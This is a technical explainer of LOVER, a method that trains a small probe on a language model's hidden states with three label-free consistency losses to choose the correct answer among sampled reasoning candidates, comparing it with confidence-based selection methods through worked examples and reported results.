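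This step takes less computation if the software reuses earlier work. While a model writes a solution, it normally caches intermediate results for every token. A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the cached results stay valid when a sentence is added at the end. The model then processes only the two added sentences, about six tokens each. Without the cache, it has to process the question and the solution again for each added sentence.

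Suppose a question has 60 tokens and each of ten solutions has 150. The model processes 60 + 10 × 150 = 1,560 tokens to write the solutions. With the cache, the assertions add 10 × 2 × 6 = 120 tokens, or 8%. Without it, they add 10 × 2 × (60 + 150 + 6) = 4,320 tokens, nearly three times as many as writing the solutions. The added time is proportionally smaller, because a model can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write new ones in sequence.

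The pseudocode in Wang and colleagues' paper uses the slower method, running a full pass through the model for each assertion. It also rebuilds each text in a "Q: … A: …" format, and the cache is valid only if the model wrote the solution after exactly the same tokens. Stopping each pass at layer 20 could also save computation, since the later layers cannot affect the vector that LOVER uses. In Mistral-7B, this would skip three eighths of the layers.

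The probe is tiny compared with the language model, and training it takes little compute once the hidden states exist. The frozen language model needs to process each training assertion only once. Ten candidates for each of the 7,000 GSM8K training questions would produce 140,000 vectors, two per candidate. At two bytes per number, they would take up a little over a gigabyte.

In practice, reading hidden states requires having the model's weights and running it on one's own hardware. Wang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of LOVER. Some model APIs return the probabilities of a few tokens along with the text, but those aren't enough to reconstruct a layer-20 vector. The branching step needs only the most probable first tokens and a way to make the model continue from each.

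LOVER could score a closed model's solutions by using the hidden states of an openly available model that processes them. The features would then reflect the information the open model encodes about the solutions, which may be less than the closed model encodes. The experiments do not test this. A trained probe also works only with one model and one layer, because the same position in the hidden-state vector has no shared meaning across models.

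### The choice of layer

Some general evidence supports using a middle layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean et al. (2025) found that intermediate layers consistently gave better features than the last layer on 32 text-embedding tasks, in which a vector has to represent the content of a text. But those tasks did not involve checking chains of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested five layers of Mistral-7B on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They used two rules for turning scores into an answer. The "sum" rule adds the scores in each answer group and picks the group with the highest total. The "max" rule picks the answer of the single highest-scoring candidate.

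| Dataset and rule | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, sum | 51.82% | 51.91% | 53.14% | 52.41% | 52.22% |
| GSM8K, max | 36.26% | 37.28% | 50.41% | 32.16% | 38.80% |
| MMLU-Pro, sum | 41.32% | 41.34% | 41.82% | 41.25% | 41.37% |
| MMLU-Pro, max | 38.78% | 39.46% | 40.36% | 38.07% | 38.10% |

With the sum rule, the best and worst layers differ by only 1.3 points on GSM8K, or about 17 of the 1,319 test questions. Larger groups tend to have higher totals, so the sum rule keeps much of the information in a majority vote even when the individual scores are poor. Still, all five layers beat the majority vote's 43.82% by at least eight points. Success at a layer as early as layer 5 may come from a simpler signal than correctness.

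The max rule depends on the quality of individual scores, and its results on GSM8K range from 32.16% to 50.41%. Only layer 20 beats the majority vote. It leads layer 15 by 13 points and layer 25 by 18, which are surprisingly large gaps compared with 0.9 and 2.3 points on MMLU-Pro. Some of the GSM8K peak may be due to luck in the probe's random starting weights, which made a large difference to CCS on some datasets. The paper gives one figure per layer and no measure of how much it varies between training runs.

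Layer 20 is both the default and the best of the five layers on the test questions, under both rules and on both datasets. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. They set aside 473 GSM8K training questions for validation but don't say whether they used them to pick the layer. If they picked it from the test results, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. For the sum rule on GSM8K, the overstatement could hardly exceed 1.3 points, the gap between the best and worst layers. The max result is much less secure, because accuracy under that rule is more than eleven points lower at every other layer in the table.

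The paper also doesn't describe the mean subtraction used in CCS. Its formulas and pseudocode both feed the hidden state directly into the probe, so the difference between the words "true" and "false" stays in the features. A probe could therefore make every pair look consistent by detecting that word alone, which mean subtraction is meant to prevent in CCS. To rule this out, LOVER needs a constraint that compares different answers to the same question.

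## The three constraints that replace labels

LOVER's training loss adds up three penalties, each for breaking a logical rule about the candidates for one question. Negation consistency, which comes from CCS, requires that a candidate not be both true and false. Intra-group consistency requires candidates with the same final answer to be right or wrong together. Inter-group consistency requires exactly one answer group to be right. The two group rules connect the candidates to one another, which CCS does not do. They also raise the loss for a probe that relies only on whether an assertion ends in "true" or "false".

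### The probe and its two outputs

The probe is a small neural network with two hidden layers. In the usual form of such a network, it turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability $p$ in three steps:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(W_2 u + b_2), \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top v + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features, whereas the linear probe in CCS can only add up their separate contributions. The same probe scores both assertions for every candidate, so candidate $i$ gets two numbers, $p_i^+$ for "This is a true answer." and $p_i^-$ for "This is a false answer."

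Logical rules use true-or-false values, which training cannot adjust gradually. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each rule with a smooth penalty on the probabilities, which is zero when they satisfy the rule exactly. The optimiser then changes the probe's weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

### Negation consistency

The negation loss is the CCS loss, summed over the question's $N$ candidates:

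$$L_{\text{neg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right]$$

As in CCS, this constraint penalises a probe that gives both assertions the same probability. The probe can still get a negation loss of zero by giving every "true" assertion a probability of 1 and every "false" assertion a probability of 0, whatever the candidate contains.

### Intra-group consistency

If $A_k$ is the set of candidates in group $k$, the intra-group loss is

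$$L_{\text{intra}} = \sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{i,j \in A_k}\left[(p_i^+ - p_j^+)^2 + (p_i^- - p_j^-)^2\right].$$

This penalty stops the probe from accepting one candidate and rejecting another with the same answer. In the earlier beekeeper example, where the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 to candidate 1 but 0.1 and 0.9 to candidate 2, the intra-group loss is 2.56.

The inner sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each pair of candidates twice. Large groups have a strong influence because they contain more pairs. If one member of a group differs by $d$ on the "true" assertion from the others, which all agree, the loss from that assertion is $2d^2$ in a group of two and $18d^2$ in a group of ten.

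### Inter-group consistency

For the last rule, LOVER picks one candidate $a_k$ at random from each group and compares these representatives:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_{a_k}^+ - 1\right)^2 - \sum_{k=1}^{M} \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{p_{a_k}^+}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} p_{a_l}^+}$$

The squared part is zero when the representatives' probabilities add up to 1. If the probe gives 18 and 20 a probability of 0.9 each and gives 9 a probability of 0, this part is $(1.8-1)^2 = 0.64$.

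Probabilities of one third for each of three groups also add up to 1, but they don't favour any answer. Wang and colleagues observed that training with the squared part alone tends towards such uniform values, so they added the second part, the entropy of the representatives' shares $\hat p_k$. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread, from zero when one group has all of it to a maximum of $\ln M$ when all the groups have equal shares.

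If training picks new representatives each time it returns to a question, the inter-group penalty partly duplicates the intra-group penalty. For the probabilities to add up to 1 whichever representatives are picked, exchanging one member of a group for another must leave the total unchanged, so all members of a group must have the same $p^+$.

### A worked example

LOVER's total loss is the unweighted sum $L_{\text{neg}} + L_{\text{intra}} + L_{\text{inter}}$. Suppose that, partway through training, a probe gives the beekeeper's six candidates the following probabilities.

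| Candidate | Answer | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | $(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2$ | $\min(p^+, p^-)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two columns add up to 0.05 and 0.43, so the negation loss is 0.48.

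In the group that answers 18, the "true" probabilities differ by 0.1 and the "false" probabilities are equal. The squared difference is 0.01, and counting the pair twice gives 0.02. In the group that answers 20, the squared differences add up to 0.02 for the "true" assertions and 0.06 for the "false" ones, which gives 0.16 after doubling. Candidate 6 is the only one in its group, so it adds nothing, and the intra-group loss is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18.

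If the representatives are candidates 1, 3 and 6, their "true" probabilities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 above 1, so the squared part is 0.04. Dividing each probability by 1.2 gives shares of 0.667, 0.25 and 0.083, whose entropy is 0.824. The inter-group loss is the sum of the squared part and the entropy, 0.864, and the total is about 1.52.

Other probes would have the following losses on the same problem.

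| Probabilities | Negation | Intra-group | Inter-group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| Accepts 18 and rejects 20 and 9, with full confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every assertion | 1.50 | 0 | 1.35 | 2.85 |
| 1 for every "true" assertion, 0 for every "false" one | 0 | 0 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 0.2 for every "true" assertion, 0.8 for every "false" one | 0.24 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.50 |

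The last two probes respond only to the final sentence. The one with full confidence in every "true" assertion has a very high loss because it accepts three different answers. The one in the last row is less confident and has the lowest loss of any probe of this kind. Its loss is slightly lower than the worked example's, even though it gives every candidate the same score and the worked example ranks both correct candidates first. A modest fall in the loss is therefore not evidence that the probe has become more accurate.

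To get the loss below about 1.50 on this problem, the probe must give different groups different probabilities. Any probe that ignores the candidates gives all the representatives equal shares, so its entropy stays at $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The entropy penalty provides most of the incentive to tell the groups apart, but it doesn't determine which group the probe accepts, since accepting 20 alone would also bring the loss to zero.

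### How the loss settles polarity

CCS does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". LOVER's formulas usually do so without labels, although Wang and colleagues do not explain how. We can derive this by taking a confident probe that accepts one group and rejects the others, and replacing every probability $p$ with $1-p$.

The negation loss stays at zero, because each candidate's two probabilities still add up to 1 and one of them is still zero. The intra-group loss also stays the same, because the swap only reverses the sign of each difference and the loss squares those differences. Only the inter-group loss can change.

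Before the swap, one representative has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, so the inter-group loss is zero. Afterwards, one has 0 and the other $M-1$ have 1. For two or more groups, the loss becomes

$$\left[(M-1) - 1\right]^2 + \ln(M-1) = (M-2)^2 + \ln(M-1).$$

With a single group, the swap lowers its probability from 1 to 0, and the squared part becomes 1. The entropy remains zero because one group always has the whole share, however small its probability. (At exactly zero, the share would be undefined, but a sigmoid never quite reaches zero.)

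| Number of answer groups | Loss before the swap | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 66.20 |

With only two groups, a probe that accepts one and rejects the other still does so when reversed, so the rule that only one group is right can't distinguish the probe from its reverse. With three or more groups, the reversed probe accepts too many and violates the rule. The same happens with less confident probabilities, and reversing all the values in the worked example raises the total loss from 1.52 to 2.29.

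LOVER needs only a count of the different answers to determine polarity, not the combined statements that Burns and colleagues proposed for CCS. A single question with ten different answers counts as much as 66 unanimous ones, so questions with many different answers have by far the most influence on the result. Answers this scattered often mean that the model doesn't know how to solve the problem.

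Yes/no questions are an exception. Wang and colleagues used only the yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to make answers easier to extract. If every candidate for such a question has a readable answer, the candidates form at most two groups. Questions on which the candidates disagree then provide no information about polarity, so polarity depends entirely on the questions on which they all agree.

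### Unanimous questions as labels

When all the candidates for a question agree, the inter-group loss reduces to $(p^+ - 1)^2$, which is the squared error of a supervised probe on a candidate labelled "true". LOVER therefore treats every unanimous answer as correct. This assumed label, usually called a pseudo-label, comes from agreement among the model's own answers.

These pseudo-labels can be wrong because a model's answers can agree and still be incorrect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting, it was wrong 28% of the time. Unanimous answers on grade-school arithmetic are probably much more reliable,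 because GPQA Diamond consists of hard four-option questions and 80% agreement is a looser standard than unanimity.

Larger models don't necessarily make fewer unanimous mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models and drew 15 more samples for each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original answer in meaning. On science questions, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

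Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect from hidden states. Tan and colleagues trained probes with correctness labels and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the figure was 92% when the incorrect answers varied between samples and 79% when they were self-consistent. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 89% to 83%. The LOVER experiments used models from both families at the same sizes. LOVER is likely to detect these errors less reliably than the labelled probes did, since it is trained to score them as true.

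When all the candidates agree, the question needs no selector at test time. But a unanimous error can do harm in training, because it trains the probe to score that error's features highly. The probe may then give a high score to a wrong answer with the same features on a question where the candidates disagree.

Too many unanimous questions in a training set cause another problem, even if all the answers are right. Every pseudo-label from these questions is "true", so a probe can fit them by detecting the word "true" at the end of the assertion. The questions help fix polarity, but the probe can't learn from them how right candidates differ from wrong ones.

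Strong models can produce a lot of such data. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on 77 questions from the American law school admission test. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, gave the same answer five times out of five on 92.2% of them, and GPT-5 did so on 97.4%. Suppose LOVER used these answers from QwQ-32B, and each of the six questions where they differed had two answer groups. A probe that always gives "true" assertions 1 and "false" assertions 0 would have an average loss of only 0.13 per question. LOVER's first-token branching might produce more disagreement than ordinary sampling, but the LOVER paper doesn't report how often answers were unanimous.

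### When no candidate is right

The inter-group loss relies on one group being right, which fails when every group is wrong. Suppose the beekeeper's six candidates had given only 20, 24 and 9, all of them wrong. An accurate probe would reject them all, for example by giving every "true" assertion 0.01 and every "false" assertion 0.99. Its loss would be about 2.04, while accepting any one of these answers with full confidence would reduce the loss to zero. Training on such a question therefore pushes the probe away from rejecting all the wrong answers.

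The group that benefits is likely to be the one the probe already prefers, because strengthening that preference is usually the quickest way to lower the entropy. If the preferred answer is wrong but resembles the right answers to other questions, this may do little damage. It does more damage if the answer contains recognisable signs of a mistake, because the probe then learns to treat those signs as evidence of truth.

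Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing a pass@10 of 91.43%, which is identical to LOVER's own accuracy with their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. If the figure refers to that model and the same candidates, it must be wrong, because the supervised version of the probe reached 92.11% and the true pass@10 must be at least that high. The assumption would then hold for Qwen slightly more often than the paper suggests.

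The assumption is less likely to hold for Mistral-7B, the model used in most of the paper's detailed tests. The supervised probe picked a right answer for 61.18% of the GSM8K test questions, so pass@10 is at least that high. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining 39% had a right answer among their candidates. If the training questions are similar, the loss could reward a wrong answer on a substantial share of them. LOVER still beat majority voting by nine points with this model, which suggests that the method can work even when the assumption fails on a fair number of questions.

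Reasoning models change the form of the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights the same. The comparison uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the index is

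$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

In the original beekeeper example, three of the four wrong candidates answer 20 and one answers 9, so $C = (3 \times 2)/(4 \times 3) = 0.5$.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of different answers fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning models also make fewer errors. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

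For LOVER, this means fewer questions without a right candidate, but also fewer answer groups on the questions that still lack one. When all the candidates on such a question agree, the loss trains the probe to label their shared wrong answer "true" rather than to choose between wrong answers. More questions will also have exactly two groups, which provide no information about polarity.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If the extraction rule treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers, two groups may both be right. The inter-group loss then rewards the probe for rejecting one of them, even if the reasoning behind both is sound.

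### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose another candidate for the beekeeper's problem wrote "Three jars are gone, and 3 × 2 = 6; 12 + 6 = 18". The final answer is right, but the calculation makes no sense. If the probe gave this candidate's assertions 0.3 and 0.7 and a sound candidate's assertions 0.9 and 0.1, the pair would add 1.44 to the intra-group loss. Training would pull the two candidates' scores together and might teach the probe to ignore the faulty calculation.

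This is a defect if the verifier is meant to find a solution that someone can rely on or learn from, but not if it only has to choose a final answer. In that case both candidates deserve a high score, because both lead to 18. The phrase "a true answer" leaves it ambiguous whether the verifier should judge answers or reasoning, but LOVER's intra-group rule commits it to judging answers.

The conflict is rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics check solutions from twelve open models. The table covers only solutions with a correct final answer.

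| Source of the problems | Share with at least one faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

At least three experts had to agree on where the first error was, or that there was none. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the increase with difficulty is too large for these exclusions to explain easily.

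More capable models still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested several on 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of the 29 solutions with correct answers from GPT-5, and in 12 of 25 from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. These rates are much higher than they would be on an ordinary test because of how the questions were selected.

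Faulty reasoning also weakens the evidence for the rule that one group is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer affects pass@N more than other measures, because one lucky solution among many is enough for a question to count as solved. A group can therefore have the right answer but contain no sound reasoning, and then even a probe that could detect sound reasoning would have no basis for selecting that group.

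### Removing one constraint at a time

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B's probe without each constraint in turn. The table gives the results under the sum and max rules.

| Training loss | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, max | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three constraints | 53.14% | 50.41% | 41.82% | 40.36% |
| Without negation | 51.78% | 34.79% | 40.07% | 37.37% |
| Without intra-group | 52.76% | 44.20% | 41.75% | 40.00% |
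| Without inter-group | 49.96% | 38.13% | 38.15% | 35.44% |

Under the sum rule, the inter-group constraint matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MMLU-Pro. Removing the intra-group constraint lowers accuracy by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, a GSM8K difference of about five of the 1,319 test questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the intra-group constraint has limited value because a shared answer doesn't guarantee equally good reasoning. That is plausible for MMLU-Pro, but only a small percentage of correct GSM8K answers involve faulty steps, so the constraint's overlap with the inter-group penalty may be a better explanation there.

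According to the paper, a probe trained without the inter-group loss tends to give every "true" assertion 1 and every "false" assertion 0, and one trained without the negation loss tends to give both assertions the same probability. Neither collapse was complete. LOVER scores a candidate by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, as CCS does, so a complete collapse would give every candidate a score of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The sum rule would then count votes, and GSM8K accuracy would be close to the majority vote's 43.82%. Accuracy was 49.96% without the inter-group loss and 51.78% without the negation loss.

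The incomplete probes therefore kept some useful information on GSM8K, or at least enough to settle close votes. On MMLU-Pro, both probes did worse than the majority vote, which scored 41.07%. The version without the inter-group loss had nothing to determine its polarity, so another training run might have given quite different results.

Under the max rule, removing a constraint lowers GSM8K accuracy by much more, between 6 points (intra-group) and 16 points (negation). But even the complete version scored below 39% at every tested layer except layer 20, no better than most of the incomplete versions. Some of the constraints' apparent benefit may therefore be luck in one training run. The clearest result under this rule is on MMLU-Pro, where removing the inter-group constraint gave 35.44%, well below the complete version's score at any layer.

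None of these tests removes the entropy penalty on its own, but Wang and colleagues also tried a different inter-group loss without one. It starts from the logical statement that group 1 is right and the others are wrong, or group 2 is right and the others are wrong, and so on. A product t-norm, a standard way of extending logic to values between 0 and 1, replaces "and" with multiplication and "not $p$" with $1-p$. In the usual version, "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$.

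For the representatives in the worked example, the three alternatives have values of 0.504, 0.054 and 0.014, and the whole statement has a value of 0.54. That value would be 1 if the probe assigned one group a probability of 1 and the others 0, and 0.38 if it assigned every group one third. A loss that rewards higher values therefore discourages uniform probabilities without a separate penalty. It also determines the probe's polarity in the same cases as the default loss, because reversing the probe makes the statement false when there is one group or at least three.

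On GSM8K, this variant scored 52.99% with the sum rule, answering two fewer questions correctly than the default. With the max rule it scored 46.39%, four points below the default. For the sum rule, requiring one group to win seems to matter more than the formula used to require it.

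## Selecting the answer by probe score or by model output

LOVER's trained probe can score the candidates for any new question, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose one answer. Other methods choose without reading hidden states, using model outputs such as final answers, token probabilities or text length. Several of them add almost no computation, so LOVER's added complexity is worthwhile only if it selects better than they do.

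### From two probabilities to one answer

Both $p_i^+$ and $1-p_i^-$ estimate the probability that candidate $i$ is right. LOVER averages them into a path score:

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_i^+ + (1-p_i^-)\right]$$

The path score equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i^+ - p_i^-)$, so it depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. If the probe gives 0.9 to both assertions, it provides no evidence for or against the candidate, and the path score is 0.5.

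The max rule then picks the answer with the highest single path score, and the sum rule picks the answer whose group has the highest total. With the probabilities from the earlier worked example, the beekeeper's candidates compare as follows.

| Answer | Path scores | Votes | Highest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.80, 0.75 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
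| 9 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both rules return 18, the correct answer, while majority voting returns 20. Suppose the probe wrongly gives candidate 6 a score of 0.85 instead of 0.15. The max rule then returns 9, because 0.85 is the highest score. The sum rule still returns 18, because the scores for 18 total 1.55, well above 0.85.

If every candidate has the same score $c$, a group of $n$ candidates has a total of $cn$, and the sum rule becomes majority voting. In general, a smaller group wins only if its average score exceeds the larger group's by a greater factor than the ratio of their sizes. In the table, the average score for the answer 18 must be more than 1.5 times the average for 20, and it is 2.4 times. Even with a perfect score of 1, a lone correct candidate beats nine that agree on a wrong answer only if the nine average less than 0.11.

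The sum rule needs scores that are well spread out as well as in the right order. Replacing each score $r$ in the table with $0.5 + 0.1r$ keeps the order, so the max rule still returns 18. But the totals become 1.155 for 18 and 1.595 for 20, so the sum rule now returns 20. LOVER's training helps because its loss favours probabilities near 0 and 1. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the sum rule beat the max rule in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

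Like majority voting, the sum rule splits an answer's support when the answer is worded in different ways. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) avoids exact matching. It uses a separate text model to convert each final answer into a vector, then chooses the answer whose vector is nearest the average.

### Confidence in the answer tokens

CoT-Decoding, which Wang and Zhou designed for their branched candidates, scores how clearly the model prefers each token of the final answer to the runner-up. If $A$ is the set of positions that the answer's tokens occupy, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at position $t$, the score is

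$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right).$$

Suppose the answer has two tokens. If the top probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and the runners-up have 0.05 and 0.2, the margins are 0.85 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.675. The method must first find the answer in the text. For arithmetic, it can take the last number. It can also add "So the answer is" to the solution, let the model continue, and find where the words the model adds appear earlier in the text.

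In the earlier example about the price of 16 glasses, the four candidates that answered 60 scored between 0.029 and 0.058, and the one that correctly answered 64 scored 0.994. Wang and Zhou's preferred rule adds up the scores for each answer, as LOVER's sum rule does. The totals are 0.177 for 60 and 0.994 for 64, so the rule selects 64, although a majority vote would select 60.

The margin is much more useful than the probability of the whole text. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, choosing the most probable of PaLM 2's ten candidates gave 37% accuracy, or 51% after adjusting for length. Choosing the one with the largest margin gave 72%.

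Much of this success may come from detecting whether a candidate contains reasoning. The candidate with the largest margin contained reasoning on 88% of those questions. When every candidate shows its steps, the margin has less to detect. A model that has just written "10 × 2 =" will probably be almost certain of "20", even if the 10 is wrong. Consistent with this, when Wang and Zhou prompted PaLM 2 for steps, the candidate with the largest margin was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a majority vote over ordinary samples. Choosing the answer with the largest total margin across candidates gave 87.0%.

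Without the prompt, CoT-Decoding beat that vote by far more, 64.1% to 40.6%. But the methods in these comparisons differed in their candidates as well as their selection rules, so the gaps include the benefit of branching. In Wang and colleagues' GSM8K test with Mistral-7B, where both methods used the same branched candidates, CoT-Decoding scored 3.9 points higher than the vote.

### Confidence over the whole solution

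Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the model's predictions at every token of the solution. Their score, self-certainty, measures how far these predictions are from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a solution of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\frac{1}{p_t(v)} - \log V\right),$$

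where $C$ is the self-certainty and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$.

With a four-token vocabulary, equal probabilities give a score of 0, while 0.97 for one token and 0.01 for each of the others gives 2.08. If two tokens have 0.49 each and the other two have 0.01 each, the score is 1.27, even though the top two tokens are equally likely. The score therefore depends heavily on how little probability the model assigns to unlikely tokens.

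When answers can be compared, choosing the candidate with the highest self-certainty is less accurate than majority voting. With 64 candidates from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the MATH benchmark, the most certain candidate was right 56.7% of the time, and the majority vote 63.4%. Grouping candidates by answer and choosing the group with the highest average certainty gave only 32.9%, probably because a rare answer can win with just one overconfident candidate. Choosing the group with the highest total certainty gave 63.5%.

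Kang and colleagues got a slightly better result, 64.1%, by replacing the scores with ranks. In their version of Borda voting, the candidate ranked $r$ out of $N$ gets $(N-r+1)^p$ votes. Setting $p$ to 0 gives majority voting, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked candidate's answer wins. Ranks remove the sum rule's dependence on how the scores are spread, but the result now depends on $p$.

Suppose self-certainty ranked the beekeeper's candidates in the order of their numbers. With $p = 1$, 18 gets 6 + 5 = 11 votes and 20 gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so 18 wins. With $p = 0.3$, which Kang and colleagues suggest for up to 16 candidates, 20 wins by 4.14 to 3.33. They recommend finding the best $p$ by trial, which requires labelled questions. Even with the best value, self-certainty beat majority voting by only about 0.4 points on average across four benchmarks. It is more useful for tasks such as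 writing code, where candidates tend to differ and a vote is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it beat greedy decoding with both models they tested.

A solution can be confident on average and still contain a weak stretch. DeepConf, the method that *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced, looks for such stretches. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) defines the confidence at position $t$ by

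$$c_t = \frac{1}{k}\left(\log\frac{1}{p_t^{(1)}} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p_t^{(k)}}\right),$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most probable tokens, 20 in that paper. When the model is sure of one token, the other 19 have tiny probabilities, which makes $c_t$ large. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window and can score the solution by its least confident window. Other versions use the weakest tenth of the windows or only the end of the solution.

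The original window covers 2,048 tokens. A typical GSM8K solution fits inside it, so the solution's score is its average confidence. For this reason, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) shortened the window to 64 tokens.

DeepConf weights each solution's vote by confidence and can first discard all but the most confident 10% or 90% of the solutions. To save computation, it can also set a threshold from a few complete solutions, stop any later solution whose window confidence falls below it, and end generation once enough votes agree.

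The effect on accuracy may be small with a moderate number of candidates. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 solutions per question and found that DeepConf-style weights barely changed the majority vote's results, except when only the top 10% of solutions (about 13) could vote. The original DeepConf tests used 512 solutions, so the same cutoff leaves about 51 voters. For this reason, the paper doesn't treat its result as evidence against the idea.

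A model can also be more confident in its wrong solutions than in its correct ones. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one for the same problem, where random scores would give 50%. For Ministral3-14B, a reasoning model, the figure on four benchmarks was between 32% and 41% for self-certainty and between 35% and 42% for the version of DeepConf that scores the end of the solution. Giving this model's confident solutions more votes would therefore favour mistakes. Confidence methods assume in advance that higher confidence indicates a correct solution, whereas LOVER's loss can usually determine from the number of different answers whether high or low scores indicate correctness.

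### Regenerating the end of a solution

Iwase and colleagues propose prefix consistency, a signal that needs no probabilities. It keeps the first 75% of a solution's tokens, has the model generate the rest again, and checks whether the answer changes. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1. If the answers differ, each gets $(1/2)^n$, which is one eighth for the strongest version, $n = 3$.

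In the beekeeper's problem, candidates 3 and 4 have probably left out the gift by the three-quarter point, so they are likely to arrive at 20 again. Candidate 5 could still subtract the gift, and candidate 6 could still multiply by the price. If both do so and the others repeat their answers, 18 gets 2.25 votes and 20 gets 2.125. The method then corrects the majority's mistake, but only narrowly, because candidates 3 and 4 repeat their wrong answer.

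With $n = 1$, the weighting is an ordinary vote over all twelve answers, with each answer counting as half a vote. Higher powers give an answer extra weight when it appears twice in the same pair.

A case with only two possible answers shows how much this can help. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a candidate is right, $r_C$ the probability that a right answer reappears, and $r_W$ the same probability for a wrong one. When an answer changes, both answers get equal weight and cancel out, so only the repeated ones matter. With enough candidates, the right answer wins if $\pi r_C > (1-\pi)r_W$, or

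$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

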